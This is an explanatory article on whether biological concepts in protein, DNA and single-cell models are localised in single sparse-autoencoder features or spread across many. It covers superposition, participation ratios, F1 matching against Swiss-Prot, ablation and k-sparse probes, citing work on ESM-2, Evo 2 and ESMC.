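# Whether biological concepts sit in single features or are spread across many, and how to measure the difference

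## What it means for a concept to be localised or distributed

Researchers train neural networks on protein sequences, genomes and the gene activity of single cells, much as companies train language models on text. The training data has no labels for zinc fingers, kinases or bacterial families, but traces of such properties still appear in the numbers the networks compute. Much of the work on interpreting biological models involves finding where these traces are.

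A *concept* here is a biological property, such as "zinc finger" or "bacterial family", that has a definition outside the network and can be labelled in the data. A concept is *localised* if one direction in the network's internal numbers is enough both to read it and to change it. It is *distributed* if it needs several directions jointly under every reasonable description of those numbers. This last condition causes most of the difficulty, because the same network can look localised in one description and distributed in another.

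### The models

Protein language models take in a protein as a chain of amino acids, or residues. ESM-2, a widely studied model of this type, is trained to predict residues hidden at random, about 15% of the total, from the rest (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that such models mainly store patterns of coevolution (positions that change together across related proteins), not the physics of folding.

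Evo 2, a DNA language model from the Arc Institute, reads DNA one base at a time and predicts the next base. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters on genomes from all domains of life, with up to a million bases of context (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). Nucleotide Transformer is trained more like ESM-2, to predict hidden stretches of DNA from their surroundings. According to *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026), its second version mostly cuts the sequence into pieces of six bases, so each of its vectors usually represents six bases, compared with one in Evo 2.

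Single-cell models take as input a list of the genes active in one cell, rather than a sequence. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by how strongly the cell expresses them and predicts which gene belongs at a hidden place in the ranking. scGPT receives genes with their expression levels and predicts levels hidden during training.

### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer, the network computes a vector called the *activation* for every position in its input (a residue, piece of DNA or gene). Each entry in this vector is the value of one neuron. The smallest version of ESM-2 has six layers of 320 neurons each.

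A *direction* is a fixed vector with as many entries as the activation. To read a concept from a direction, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. To change the concept, one adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and runs the later layers on the result. A single neuron is a direction with a 1 in one entry and zeros elsewhere.

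Only 320 directions at right angles fit into 320 neurons, and there are more biological properties than that to distinguish. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. For example, suppose two neurons store three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart, with "helix" along (1, 0), "zinc finger" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "disordered region" along (−0.5, −0.87). Projecting the activation of a residue that belongs only to a helix onto these directions gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero recovers the right answer. A residue in both a helix and a zinc finger has the activation (0.5, 0.87), so both concepts read 0.5 instead of 1.

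The arrangement works as long as few concepts occur at the same position. It also leaves the neurons without clear individual meanings, since the second neuron in the example helps represent both "zinc finger" and "disordered region".

### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to undo superposition. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, gives its simplest form. An encoder turns the activation **x** into a much longer vector **z**:

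$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from **z**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction **d**ⱼ, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength zⱼ, plus a constant. The learned set of directions is the *dictionary*, and one direction with its strength on each input is a *dictionary feature*. Training lowers the loss

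$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

whose first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term is the sum of all the strengths times a weight λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) justify this penalty in *Position* on the grounds that a dataset may span a great many concepts, but a single item in it contains very few. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that one such SAE, on the protein model ESMC, uses exactly 64 of its 16,384 features for each residue. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, applies the limit to a batch of positions together, so its SAE for Evo 2 can use more features for one base than for another.

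The SAE's loss rewards short descriptions of activations and doesn't refer to biology, so whether those descriptions use biologists' categories is an empirical question. The reconstruction is also inexact. An SAE in *RumiFold* (2026), which studies a language model that folds proteins, leaves 9% of the variance unexplained. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that manipulating features cannot change the unexplained part. A concept that lies partly there will look weaker in the dictionary than it is in the network.

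### Localised relative to a basis

A *basis* is the set of directions in which one describes activations: the neurons, the features of a dictionary, or any other choice. Take a layer with two neurons and a concept that lies along (1, 0). One neuron carries it. Now turn all activations by 45 degrees and turn the weights of the next layer to match. If R is the turn and W the old weights, the new weights are WRᵀ, and

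$$(W R^{\top})(R\,\mathbf{x}) = W\mathbf{x}$$

so every output stays as it was. The concept, however, now lies along (0.71, 0.71), and someone who inspects neurons will find it spread evenly over two of them.

The *participation ratio* turns this impression into a number. For a vector **v** it is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

For (1, 0) the ratio is 1. For (0.71, 0.71) the squares are 0.5 and 0.5, the fourth powers are 0.25 and 0.25, and the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. A 30-degree rotation gives 1.6. A vector with n equal entries scores n, and small entries add little to the score. For example, a vector with one entry of 0.9 and nineteen of 0.1 scores about 1.5, although all twenty differ from zero. The ratio therefore summarises spread better than a count of active features does. However, it depends on the basis as well as the concept, since it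 went from 1 to 2 in the example without any change in what the network does.

There is some reason to treat neurons as the natural basis where the network applies a function such as ReLU to each one separately, because rotating the activations before that step would change the result. The residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, gives little reason of this kind to prefer one basis, and many SAEs are trained on it.

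In ESM-2, the choice of basis greatly affects how many concepts match a single neuron or feature. Simon and Zou found at most 46 neurons per layer that matched an annotated biological concept well, and these covered 15 concepts. In SAE features from the same network, they found up to 2,548 matches in a layer, covering 143 concepts. Part of the gain comes from having about thirty times as many candidates, since the share that matched rose only from 14% of the 320 neurons to about a quarter of the SAE features. But the rise from 15 concepts to 143 is hard to explain by that alone, especially as SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights had no features that matched these concepts.

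The same dependence appears with units larger than neurons. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that removing whole components from Geneformer and scGPT did not change the models' behaviour, while 45–59% of SAE features had biological annotations. The paper concludes that the models encode their computations in directions rather than in particular attention heads or layers, so testing only components would have missed them.

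Unlike a rotated set of axes, a dictionary has thousands of directions in a 320-dimensional space. These directions cannot all be independent, so any activation has many exact descriptions. For example, if a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), an activation on the diagonal can be described by the diagonal feature at strength 1 or by the other two at strength 0.71 each. The penalty in the loss is λ for the single feature and 1.41λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature. If training never finds the diagonal, the pair still reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the participation ratio over features is 2 instead of 1.

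Whether a concept counts as localised depends partly on the choice of basis. With labelled data, a researcher can find the direction that best predicts a concept and make it an axis, so any concept that a single direction can predict would count as localised. For the term to be meaningful, the same basis should work for many concepts rather than being chosen for one, and the direction should be enough to change the concept in the network's output as well as to predict it.

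### Four explanations of a spread

Suppose a researcher looks for a concept in an SAE's dictionary and finds that thirty features carry some of it. Splitting (narrower features divide the concept among them) and absorption (a general feature doesn't fire where a narrower one does) can both inflate this count. Of the four possible explanations for the thirty features, two concern the number of directions the network uses, one concerns the shape of the representation, and one concerns the SAE.

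The network may store the concept along a single direction, which one of the thirty features captures while the others merely correlate with it. A feature in Evo 2 that Brixi and colleagues label f/19746 looks like such a case. It fires on prophages, the remains of viruses in bacterial genomes, including a degenerate one in *E. coli*. It also fires on the CRISPR spacers that bacteria cut from viral DNA, even when the researchers scramble the spacers' sequence, which suggests that Evo 2 has not simply memorised viral sequences. These results are evidence that the concept can be read from this feature, but they do not establish that Evo 2 uses this direction, or only this one, when it predicts bases in a prophage.

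Some concepts may be encoded by **several directions used jointly**, so that no single direction is enough. In the simplest case, a concept is present when exactly one of two directions is active. No threshold along any one line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). The nearest biological candidate comes from Boltz-2, a network that predicts the structure of proteins bound to other molecules. Boltz-2 keeps one vector for each token of its input and another for each pair of tokens, and at each layer the pair vectors control how information flows between the token vectors. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) suspect that concepts are therefore spread across both kinds of vector, and built an SAE whose features decode into both at once. Its features matched 29% of annotated concepts token by token, against 0.8% for neurons of ESM-2. But this compares two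 different networks, and joint coding remains unconfirmed until someone tests whether either kind of vector is enough alone.

When some of a concept's values are closer to each other than others, a network can place them on a **curved manifold**, a low-dimensional curved surface where position represents the value. Language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) averaged Evo 2's activations for more than 2,400 bacterial species and found that distance along a curved surface follows evolutionary distance. Much of the arrangement fits into a flat ten-dimensional space, where predicted and true distances correlate at 0.98, or about 0.9 for branches of the tree held out of the fit. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), which describes a short attempt to reproduce the result, reports the same pattern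 but a correlation of only 0.504 in the flat space, and suggests that differences in the choice and processing of data may explain the gap. An SAE has only straight directions, so it can cover a curved surface by *tiling* it with many features, each active on one patch.

A concept may appear distributed because of dictionary failure, in which the network represents the concept simply but the SAE finds the wrong directions. Detecting this requires knowing the true variables, so Schuster simulated gene-expression counts from known hidden variables. In the smaller simulation, an autoencoder recovered all of these variables, and Schuster then trained many SAEs on its activations. The best plain SAEs used one to five features per variable. In SAEs with a fixed number of active features, the number of features per variable grew roughly exponentially with dictionary size. In the other SAEs, the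 growth rate depended largely on the weight of the sparsity penalty. The network and the variables were the same throughout, so these differences come from the SAEs. In the larger simulation, no single feature represented the variables at the root of the simulated process, but the network also represented those variables less well than any others, so the SAE may not be the cause.

Three kinds of test bear on the choice. A *k-sparse probe*, a classifier that may use only k features or neurons, measures how many of them reading takes. Retraining the SAE with another random seed, size or penalty shows which features return. In an *ablation*, one removes the contributions of a set S of features while the network runs,

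$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{j \in S} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

and observes the output. This is the form in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), and it leaves the unexplained remainder of the activation in place. The explanations differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | Reading | Retraining | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | One feature predicts the concept about as well as many | A feature with nearly the same direction returns | Removing that feature removes the concept's effect; removing its correlates does not |
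| Several directions used jointly | No single direction suffices, even in the raw activation | Individual features may change, but together they span the same space | Losing any needed direction does damage that the others do not make good |
| Curved manifold | Each feature reads a range of values; the exact value takes several coordinates | A larger dictionary has more and narrower features along the same surface | Removing one feature disturbs only the values in its range |
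| Dictionary failure | One direction in the raw activation does what many features do | The number of features shifts with seed, size or penalty | Single features have partial effects; removing the one underlying direction has the full effect |

A curved manifold is easy to confuse with a dictionary failure if one only retrains the dictionary at different sizes, because the number of features changes with size in both cases. Training a classifier on labelled raw activations helps, because it can find a single direction for the concept if the dictionary failed, but not if the concept lies on a curved surface such as the one for bacterial species. More than one explanation can also apply at once. Goodfire's ten flat dimensions with curvature on top already combine several directions with a manifold, and a poor dictionary could spread the concept across even more features.

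### Concepts built from parts and concepts stored redundantly

A concept can also occupy several features for two different reasons. It may consist of parts, each with its own feature. For example, a classical zinc finger holds its zinc ion with two cysteines and two histidines, and a network could use a separate feature for each of these four residues. Or the network may store the same information in several features, any one of which is enough to identify the concept.

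In principle, ablating two features, A and B, can separate these cases. Suppose removing both abolishes the network's ability to predict the concept's residues, and call that damage 1. If prediction requires A and B together, removing either one alone also does damage of 1. If each feature serves only its own residues, removing either does damage of about 0.5, and the two effects add up. If A and B are copies, removing either one alone does no damage, so removing features one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

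Evo 2 has features that seem to correspond to parts of a gene's layout. Brixi and colleagues found one for coding regions, one for introns (the stretches that a cell cuts out of the RNA copy of a gene), one for the first bases of an exon after an intron, and one for the last base of an exon before an intron. Together they mark out the structure of a gene, including in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. None of the four is a feature for "gene structure" as a whole, but each part has its own direction, so it would be odd to call the concept distributed in the sense of joint coding.

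How much of a sequence a feature fires on is separate from how many directions a concept is spread across. Simon and Zou describe a feature that fires on just two conserved positions of the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. A biologist's label covers the whole domain, yet this one direction is enough to recognise every such domain in their test set.

Whether several features are parts or copies can depend on the concept. Simon and Zou found three features in ESM-2 that fire on different regions of the binding site in kinases, the enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One fires mainly on the helix and sheet just before the catalytic loop, and the other two fire mainly on separate regions near the loop, so the three are parts of the concept "binding site". Each also fires strongly on the proteins that most activate the other two, so for the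 concept "this subtype of kinase" they are closer to copies, and removing any one of them might not change how the network processes the subtype.

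## Matching single features to biological annotations

Most of the evidence for localised concepts in biological models comes from comparing single features with the labels in a biological database. This can show that one feature is enough to read a concept from the model, but not that editing the feature is enough to change the concept, because the comparison doesn't alter the network.

### From activations to an F1 score

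A feature has a strength at every residue, whereas a database label either applies to a residue or doesn't, so comparing the two involves a threshold. InterPLM, Simon and Zou's method for ESM-2, divides each feature's strengths by the largest value it reaches on 50,000 proteins, which puts all features on a scale from 0 to 1. It then applies thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in turn, and treats the feature as on wherever its strength exceeds the threshold.

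The labels come from Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that curators check by hand. Each residue where the feature is on and the label applies is a true positive (TP). A residue where the feature is on without the label is a false positive (FP), and one where the label applies but the feature is off is a false negative (FN). These counts give

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

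Precision is the share of the feature's firing that falls on the label, and recall is the share of the label that the feature covers. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A feature with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55. For each feature-concept pair, Simon and Zou keep the threshold with the highest F1 and count the pair as a match if that F1 is above 0.5.

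They tested 433 concepts against the 10,240 features of each layer. With five thresholds, that makes about 22 million scores per layer, so some pairs could pass by luck. To guard against this, they selected pairs on 25,000 proteins and counted only those that passed again on another 25,000. Both halves came from one random sample of Swiss-Prot, so relatives of the same protein can appear in each. A feature that responds to one protein family rather than to the labelled property could therefore pass both times if that family supplied most of the examples.

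### Counting recall by domain

Swiss-Prot usually labels a domain as one continuous stretch of residues, while many features fire on only a few positions within it, which lowers their recall. For example, the tyrosine recombinase feature described above, f/7653, has perfect precision on the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test set. But it fires on only two residues per domain, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02, which makes the feature look almost unrelated to tyrosine recombinases.

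Simon and Zou therefore changed the definition of recall so that it counts domains instead of residues:

$$\text{recall}_{\text{domain}} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one true positive}}{\text{all domains with the label}}$$

Precision still counts residues. Under the new definition, the feature's recall and F1 both rise to 1.0.

This is reasonable for testing whether a feature indicates that a domain is present, but it gives a feature that covers two residues of the domain the same score as one that covers all of it. If a dictionary has ten features for a domain, each firing on a different short piece, all ten can score close to 1 and, from the scores alone, look like complete matches.

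Domain-level recall has the opposite effect when features divide a concept by protein family instead of by position. Even with perfect precision, a feature with recall r has an F1 of only 2r/(1 + r), so it needs a recall above one third to pass the 0.5 cut-off. If a domain has five equally common subfamilies and the dictionary has one perfect feature for each, every feature has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. The concept then counts as not found, although the five features together identify it without error.

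By the same arithmetic, precision must also be above one third. A feature that fires at random has a precision equal to the share of all residues that carry the label. If it fires often enough, it will hit nearly every long domain at least once, so its domain-level recall approaches 1. Random firing could therefore pass the cut-off for any label that covers more than a third of all residues. Few database labels are that common, but the example shows why the method needs a control.

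Labels that vary by residue would remove the need for domain-level recall. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* examines whether ESM-2 features can be annotated residue by residue and whether some of them correspond to local geometric structure.

### Matches in ESM-2

InterPLM's main result is that SAE features matched up to 143 concepts, while neurons matched 15. Simon and Zou evaluated both with the same procedure, scaling and thresholds. However, they trained 20 SAEs per layer and chose the one whose best features had the highest average F1 across concepts, which favours the SAEs because each layer has only one set of neurons. This selection is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference, but it means that 143 is closer to the count for a good SAE than for a typical one.

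The control used a copy of ESM-2 with the values shuffled within each weight matrix and bias vector. New SAEs were trained on its activations for the same proteins. They had hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none for Swiss-Prot concepts, probably because a shuffled network still turns each amino acid into its own vector, which an SAE can pick out. A feature for glycine is therefore weak evidence that ESM-2 has learned anything, while a feature for a zinc finger is much stronger evidence, because the same data and scoring method produced none without the trained weights. The control also makes it unlikely that random firing accounts for many of the matches.

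A feature can pass the cut-off for a database label even when another label would describe it better. Three features in one cluster match the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. One, f/1503, has an F1 of 0.998 and fires almost only on these receptors. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they also fire on other beta barrels. "Beta barrel" would describe those two better.

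Database errors can also lower scores. The feature f/939 fires on one conserved residue of the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. In one protein it fired strongly where Swiss-Prot had no Nudix label, and Simon and Zou found a reference to the motif in InterPro, a separate database. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* extends the search to more than 20 sources of annotation and reports at least 491 missing labels. When labels are missing, a feature's true precision is higher than measured. But a poor feature's false positives can also be wrongly attributed to missing labels, so the claim needs evidence independent of the feature, such as the InterPro entry.

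### How many features match one concept

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same scoring to ESM2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, and compared it with the 8-million-parameter version that Simon and Zou studied. For each network they trained a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and a Matryoshka SAE. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups and must reconstruct the activation from each group on its own, which encourages general features in the small groups and detailed ones in the rest. All four SAEs had 20,480 features, with 100 active per residue.

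The labels covered 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. A concept counted as found if at least one feature had an F1 above 0.5 for it. The last column gives the number of matching pairs divided by the number of concepts found.

| Network and SAE | Concepts found | Feature–concept pairs | Pairs per concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-3B, Matryoshka | 233 (48.9%) | 2,677 | 11.5 |
| ESM2-3B, TopK | 233 (48.9%) | 2,461 | 10.6 |
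| ESM2-8M, Matryoshka | 72 (15.1%) | 287 | 4.0 |
| ESM2-8M, TopK | 95 (20.0%) | 844 | 8.9 |

The number of matching features per concept, shown in the last column, depends heavily on the dictionary, so the figure for ESM2-3B doesn't mean that the network uses about eleven directions for a typical concept. The two SAEs for the small network describe the same activations, yet one has about four matching features per concept and the other about nine. The InterPLM dictionaries for this network are half the size and have up to 2,548 matching features for 143 concepts, or about 18 each if both maxima come from the same layer. Simon and Zou used a somewhat different list of concepts, so the comparison with their figure is rough.

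Dictionary size is one reason. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, explains in its *ESMC SAE Overview* that a small dictionary might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc-finger motifs, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. The number of features allowed to be active at each residue also matters. For a single layer of each ESMC protein model, Biohub has released dictionaries with between 8,192 and 131,072 features, of which between 16 and 512 are active per residue. Researchers could therefore measure how the number of matches changes with these two settings while the network stays fixed.

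The column does give some information about the kind of spread. Every matching feature must have a domain-level recall above one third, so at most two can match a concept without sharing any of its domains. Eleven matching features must share domains, and in ESM2-3B the average labelled domain must contain true positives from more than three of the features that match its label. These features may fire on different positions in the domain, as the kinase features do, they may be near copies, or some may belong to a broader concept, as with the beta barrels. F1 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

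The difference between the two networks is more informative than the number of pairs. The larger network's best feature had the higher F1 for about 400 of the 476 concepts, by 0.25 on average. The median of these best scores was around 0.4 for ESM2-3B and below 0.1 for the small model. But part of this gap may come from the SAEs. An activation has 320 entries in the small model and 2,560 in the large one, so a limit of 100 active features is a much weaker sparsity constraint in the small model. Simon and Zou matched 143 concepts in the same small network, which suggests that Parsan and colleagues' SAEs missed some of what it represents. Parsan and colleagues also acknowledge that another initialisation or sample of proteins might have given different features.

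Results also vary with the type of label. In ESM2-3B, both dictionaries had matching features for about 76% of the 256 domain labels and all five targeting peptides, the short sequences that direct a protein to its place in the cell, but for only 5 of the 15 zinc-finger labels and 5 or 6 of the 37 motifs. Domain-level recall may favor long domains, since a feature can match one by firing on any of its conserved positions. The network may not represent the unmatched labels, or the dictionary may have split each one into subfamily features, none of which reached a recall of one third.

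### Genomic annotations and Evo 2

The best-known evidence from DNA models consists of individual features. Brixi and colleagues' Nature paper on Evo 2 includes the prophage, intron and exon-boundary features described earlier. These show that some genomic concepts have their own feature. To learn how many do, researchers have to fix a list of concepts in advance and report those with no matching feature along with the successes.

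Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) argue that research on genomic models rarely does this. In *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, they used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and checked 100 of the results by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method, nearly half validated it by visual inspection, and 2.81% tested the findings in a laboratory. Most reported one to three cases in which the method agreed with known biology.

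They also tested how such examples can mislead. They took three DNA models, trained them to predict where five transcription factors (proteins that bind DNA and regulate genes) attach, and applied five methods that score each base by its importance to the prediction. No two methods had an average rank correlation above 0.4 across models and datasets. For CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive binding site, the high-scoring region typically overlapped the known site by more than half. For SP1 and TBP, which bind GC-rich and AT-rich DNA, the overlap was close to zero on most sequences, probably because the methods responded to the DNA's overall composition. Composition can also produce false matches for SAE features. It was still easy to find single sequences on which a method looked convincing.

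None of the five methods was an SAE, so the experiment does not measure how reliable SAE features are. The objection to selected examples still applies to SAE features, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will usually contain a few that look striking, whether or not most concepts have a matching feature. The InterPLM counts are less open to this objection, since they cover a fixed list of labels, including those that no feature matched.

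*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a benchmark of this kind to Evo 2, comparing SAE features with the model's raw embeddings in 55 evaluations based on human genome annotations. The SAE features were more interpretable in 42 evaluations, but their F1 was above 0.7 in only 26 of those. Features from intermediate layers did best.

The paper also varied the DNA used to train the SAEs. SAEs trained on several species and longer stretches of sequence recovered more human genomic features. Since Evo 2 was the same throughout, a genomic concept without a matching SAE feature may be missing from the SAE's training data but still present in Evo 2.

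The work also includes an atlas of features, which uses a graph to place related genomic concepts near each other. The graph organised them better than a comparison of the SAE's weights did. Simon and Zou used that kind of comparison on ESM-2, grouping features by their decoder directions to find the kinase and beta barrel clusters. If the result for Evo 2 holds more widely, features for related concepts can have quite different directions, and someone who looks for the rest of a concept only among the nearest directions will miss part of it.

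### Describing every feature in a dictionary

The reverse approach is to start from a feature and work out what it fires on. Simon and Zou tried this because, across layers, fewer than 20% of their features matched any Swiss-Prot concept. They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins on which a feature fired at various strengths, and asked for a description. They then tested the description by having Claude use it to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other proteins. For 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.72. The quality of a description was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11), so a feature without a database match can still be consistent enough to describe.

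Biohub (2026) applied this approach on a much larger scale when it released ESMC in May 2026. The largest version of ESMC has 6 billion parameters. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the code release for the preprint by Candido, Hayes and colleagues, a pipeline of language-model agents described all roughly 16,000 features in one dictionary by relating them to protein databases. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* identifies the language model as GPT-5 and gives the number of features in each category. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254), while catalytic function has 1,189.

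The first few descriptions in *ESMC SAE Features* show how loosely features and concepts correspond. Feature 7 is very specific. It fires on every seventh residue of coiled coils (long helices that wind around each other) and marks one face of the helix. Feature 0 fires mainly on the Nudix box but also on similar acidic motifs in other enzymes. Feature 9 fires on collagen repeats, on helices that cross the membrane and on stretches rich in proline and glycine. It is active in about a quarter of the 208 million proteins that Biohub scanned, so its precision for collagen would be poor at a low threshold.

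Other descriptions overlap. Features 6, 8 and 10 all concern membrane-crossing helices in proteins that transport molecules. Feature 8 responds more to proteins that handle sterols and lipids, and feature 10 to particular families of transporters. These features look like the result of splitting the concept "transmembrane helix" across several features, and feature 9 covers some of the same helices. Because each description covers only one feature, the table doesn't show how many of the 16,384 features are needed to find every transmembrane helix.

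For some labels, no single feature is very informative. The enzyme study looked at 4,868 microbial enzymes, of which 1,100 are hydrolases, the enzymes that use water to break bonds. The best feature for this class describes the arrangement of catalytic residues in one common type of hydrolase. Its mutual information with the class is 0.025, while knowing exactly which proteins are hydrolases would provide about 0.77 bits. The feature therefore provides at most about 5% of the information, whichever unit the study used. A linear classifier given all the features assigned 78.9% of test proteins to the correct one of 161 finer classes.

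This doesn't show that ESMC computes "hydrolase" jointly over many directions. Biochemists define hydrolases by the type of reaction they catalyse, and proteins with unrelated structures can catalyse it, so one would expect separate features for the different structures. BLASTp, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, reached 80.5% on the same task, so much of the classifier's success may also come from recognising protein families.

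### Single features that change the output

A high F1 score does not show that the network uses the feature, and features with equally clear interpretations can have different effects. Simon and Zou compared two groups of features that fire on the amino acid glycine. One group fires on glycine in general and has F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. The other fires on the glycines that occur at every third position in collagen-like proteins. Simon and Zou took a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden residue three positions later, and increased the features' activations only at the visible glycine.

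The general features made glycine more likely at the edited position and had no effect elsewhere. The periodic features also raised its probability at the hidden position, and the effect continued over several further repeats, weakening with each one. A score for how well each feature matches "glycine" would not have predicted this difference. The experiment shows that increasing these features can influence the output, but not that ESM-2 depends on them when it processes an ordinary collagen sequence.

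Parsan and colleagues ran a similar test on ESMFold, which predicts protein structures from the activations of ESM2-3B. They chose a feature that correlates strongly with hydrophobicity, the tendency of a residue to avoid water, and pushed ESM2-3B's activations for the protein myoglobin in the opposite direction. The water-exposed surface of the predicted structure grew by 31.5%, and the structure also changed when ESMFold still received the original sequence. Four randomly chosen features had little or no effect. Parsan and colleagues note that a direction found with labelled data might have worked as well as the SAE feature.

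Both experiments suggest that one feature can be enough to change a property as well as read it. But glycine is an amino acid, hydrophobicity depends largely on which amino acid is present, and SAEs found features for individual amino acids even in the network with shuffled weights. For zinc fingers and kinase binding sites, which require the trained network, the F1 scores show only that one feature is enough to read the label.

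## Counting how many features a concept needs

A *k-sparse probe* predicts a concept from at most k features or neurons. Its accuracy at k = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows how well that many features identify the concept together. A single feature's F1 score can't show this, because thirty features that each match a concept poorly might still identify it well together.

### The k-sparse probe

For a residue whose dictionary features have strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, the probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

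$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j z_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

S is the set of features the probe may use, wⱼ is the weight of feature j, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the weights is easy once S is fixed, but choosing S is hard because an InterPLM dictionary of 10,240 features has more than 10⁶¹ possible sets of twenty. Researchers therefore use shortcuts instead of trying every set.

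Most shortcuts rank the features one at a time, for example by how much their average strength differs between residues with and without the concept, and keep the top k. This works badly when features duplicate each other. If the twenty top-ranked features are near copies, the curve stays flat up to k = 20, even if the twenty-first would have added a lot. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains, and repeats with progressively smaller k. Because the weights are fitted together, the method partly accounts for overlap.

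Feature selection must also use only the training data, because a few of several thousand features will separate any small sample by luck. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore repeats the selection inside every training fold of its cross-validation when it tests probes with 1, 20 and 100 features.

Gurnee and colleagues lowered k, the number of neurons a probe can use, from 256 to 1 for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models. Some properties, such as whether a passage is in French, needed only one neuron, while others needed several. For example, three neurons in one layer respond to the phrase "social security", but each also fires on many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination observed.

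A curve that rises with k can also mean that the concept has parts. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" improves as it gains neurons, although no two of them fire for the same person. Checking which neurons fire together reveals that such a concept is a union of separate categories. But a model could also represent "living female soccer player" by combining one neuron for each of the three properties. Those neurons would all fire together, as the neurons for "social security" do, so the check would not reveal that the concept has parts.

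### Five scores to compare

The curve describes the dictionary, so it needs to be compared with what the network itself contains. This can be done with five probes for the same concept, trained and tested on the same proteins but given different inputs: the best single feature, the best k features, the full activation **x**, the SAE's reconstruction **x̂**, and the SAE's error, **e** = **x** − **x̂**. A convenient score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random residue with the concept above a random residue without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

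The numbers in this table are invented to show three patterns.

| Concept | Best feature | Best 20 features | Reconstruction | Full activation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc finger | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Kinase domain | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Metal-binding site | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

For the zinc finger, one feature does nearly as well as the full activation, which suggests that the concept is localised, at least for reading it out. The kinase domain is spread across features. One feature gives 45% of the full probe's improvement over guessing (0.21 out of 0.47), and twenty give 94%. For the metal-binding site, even a probe on the whole reconstruction does poorly, while a probe on the error does well, so this is a dictionary failure in which the SAE has left out most of the concept.

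The reason the missing information turns up in the error is simple. For any probe direction **w**,

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}^\top\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{e}$$

If metal-binding residues are 4 units higher than other residues along **w** in the activation but only 1 unit higher in the reconstruction, they must be 3 units higher in the error.

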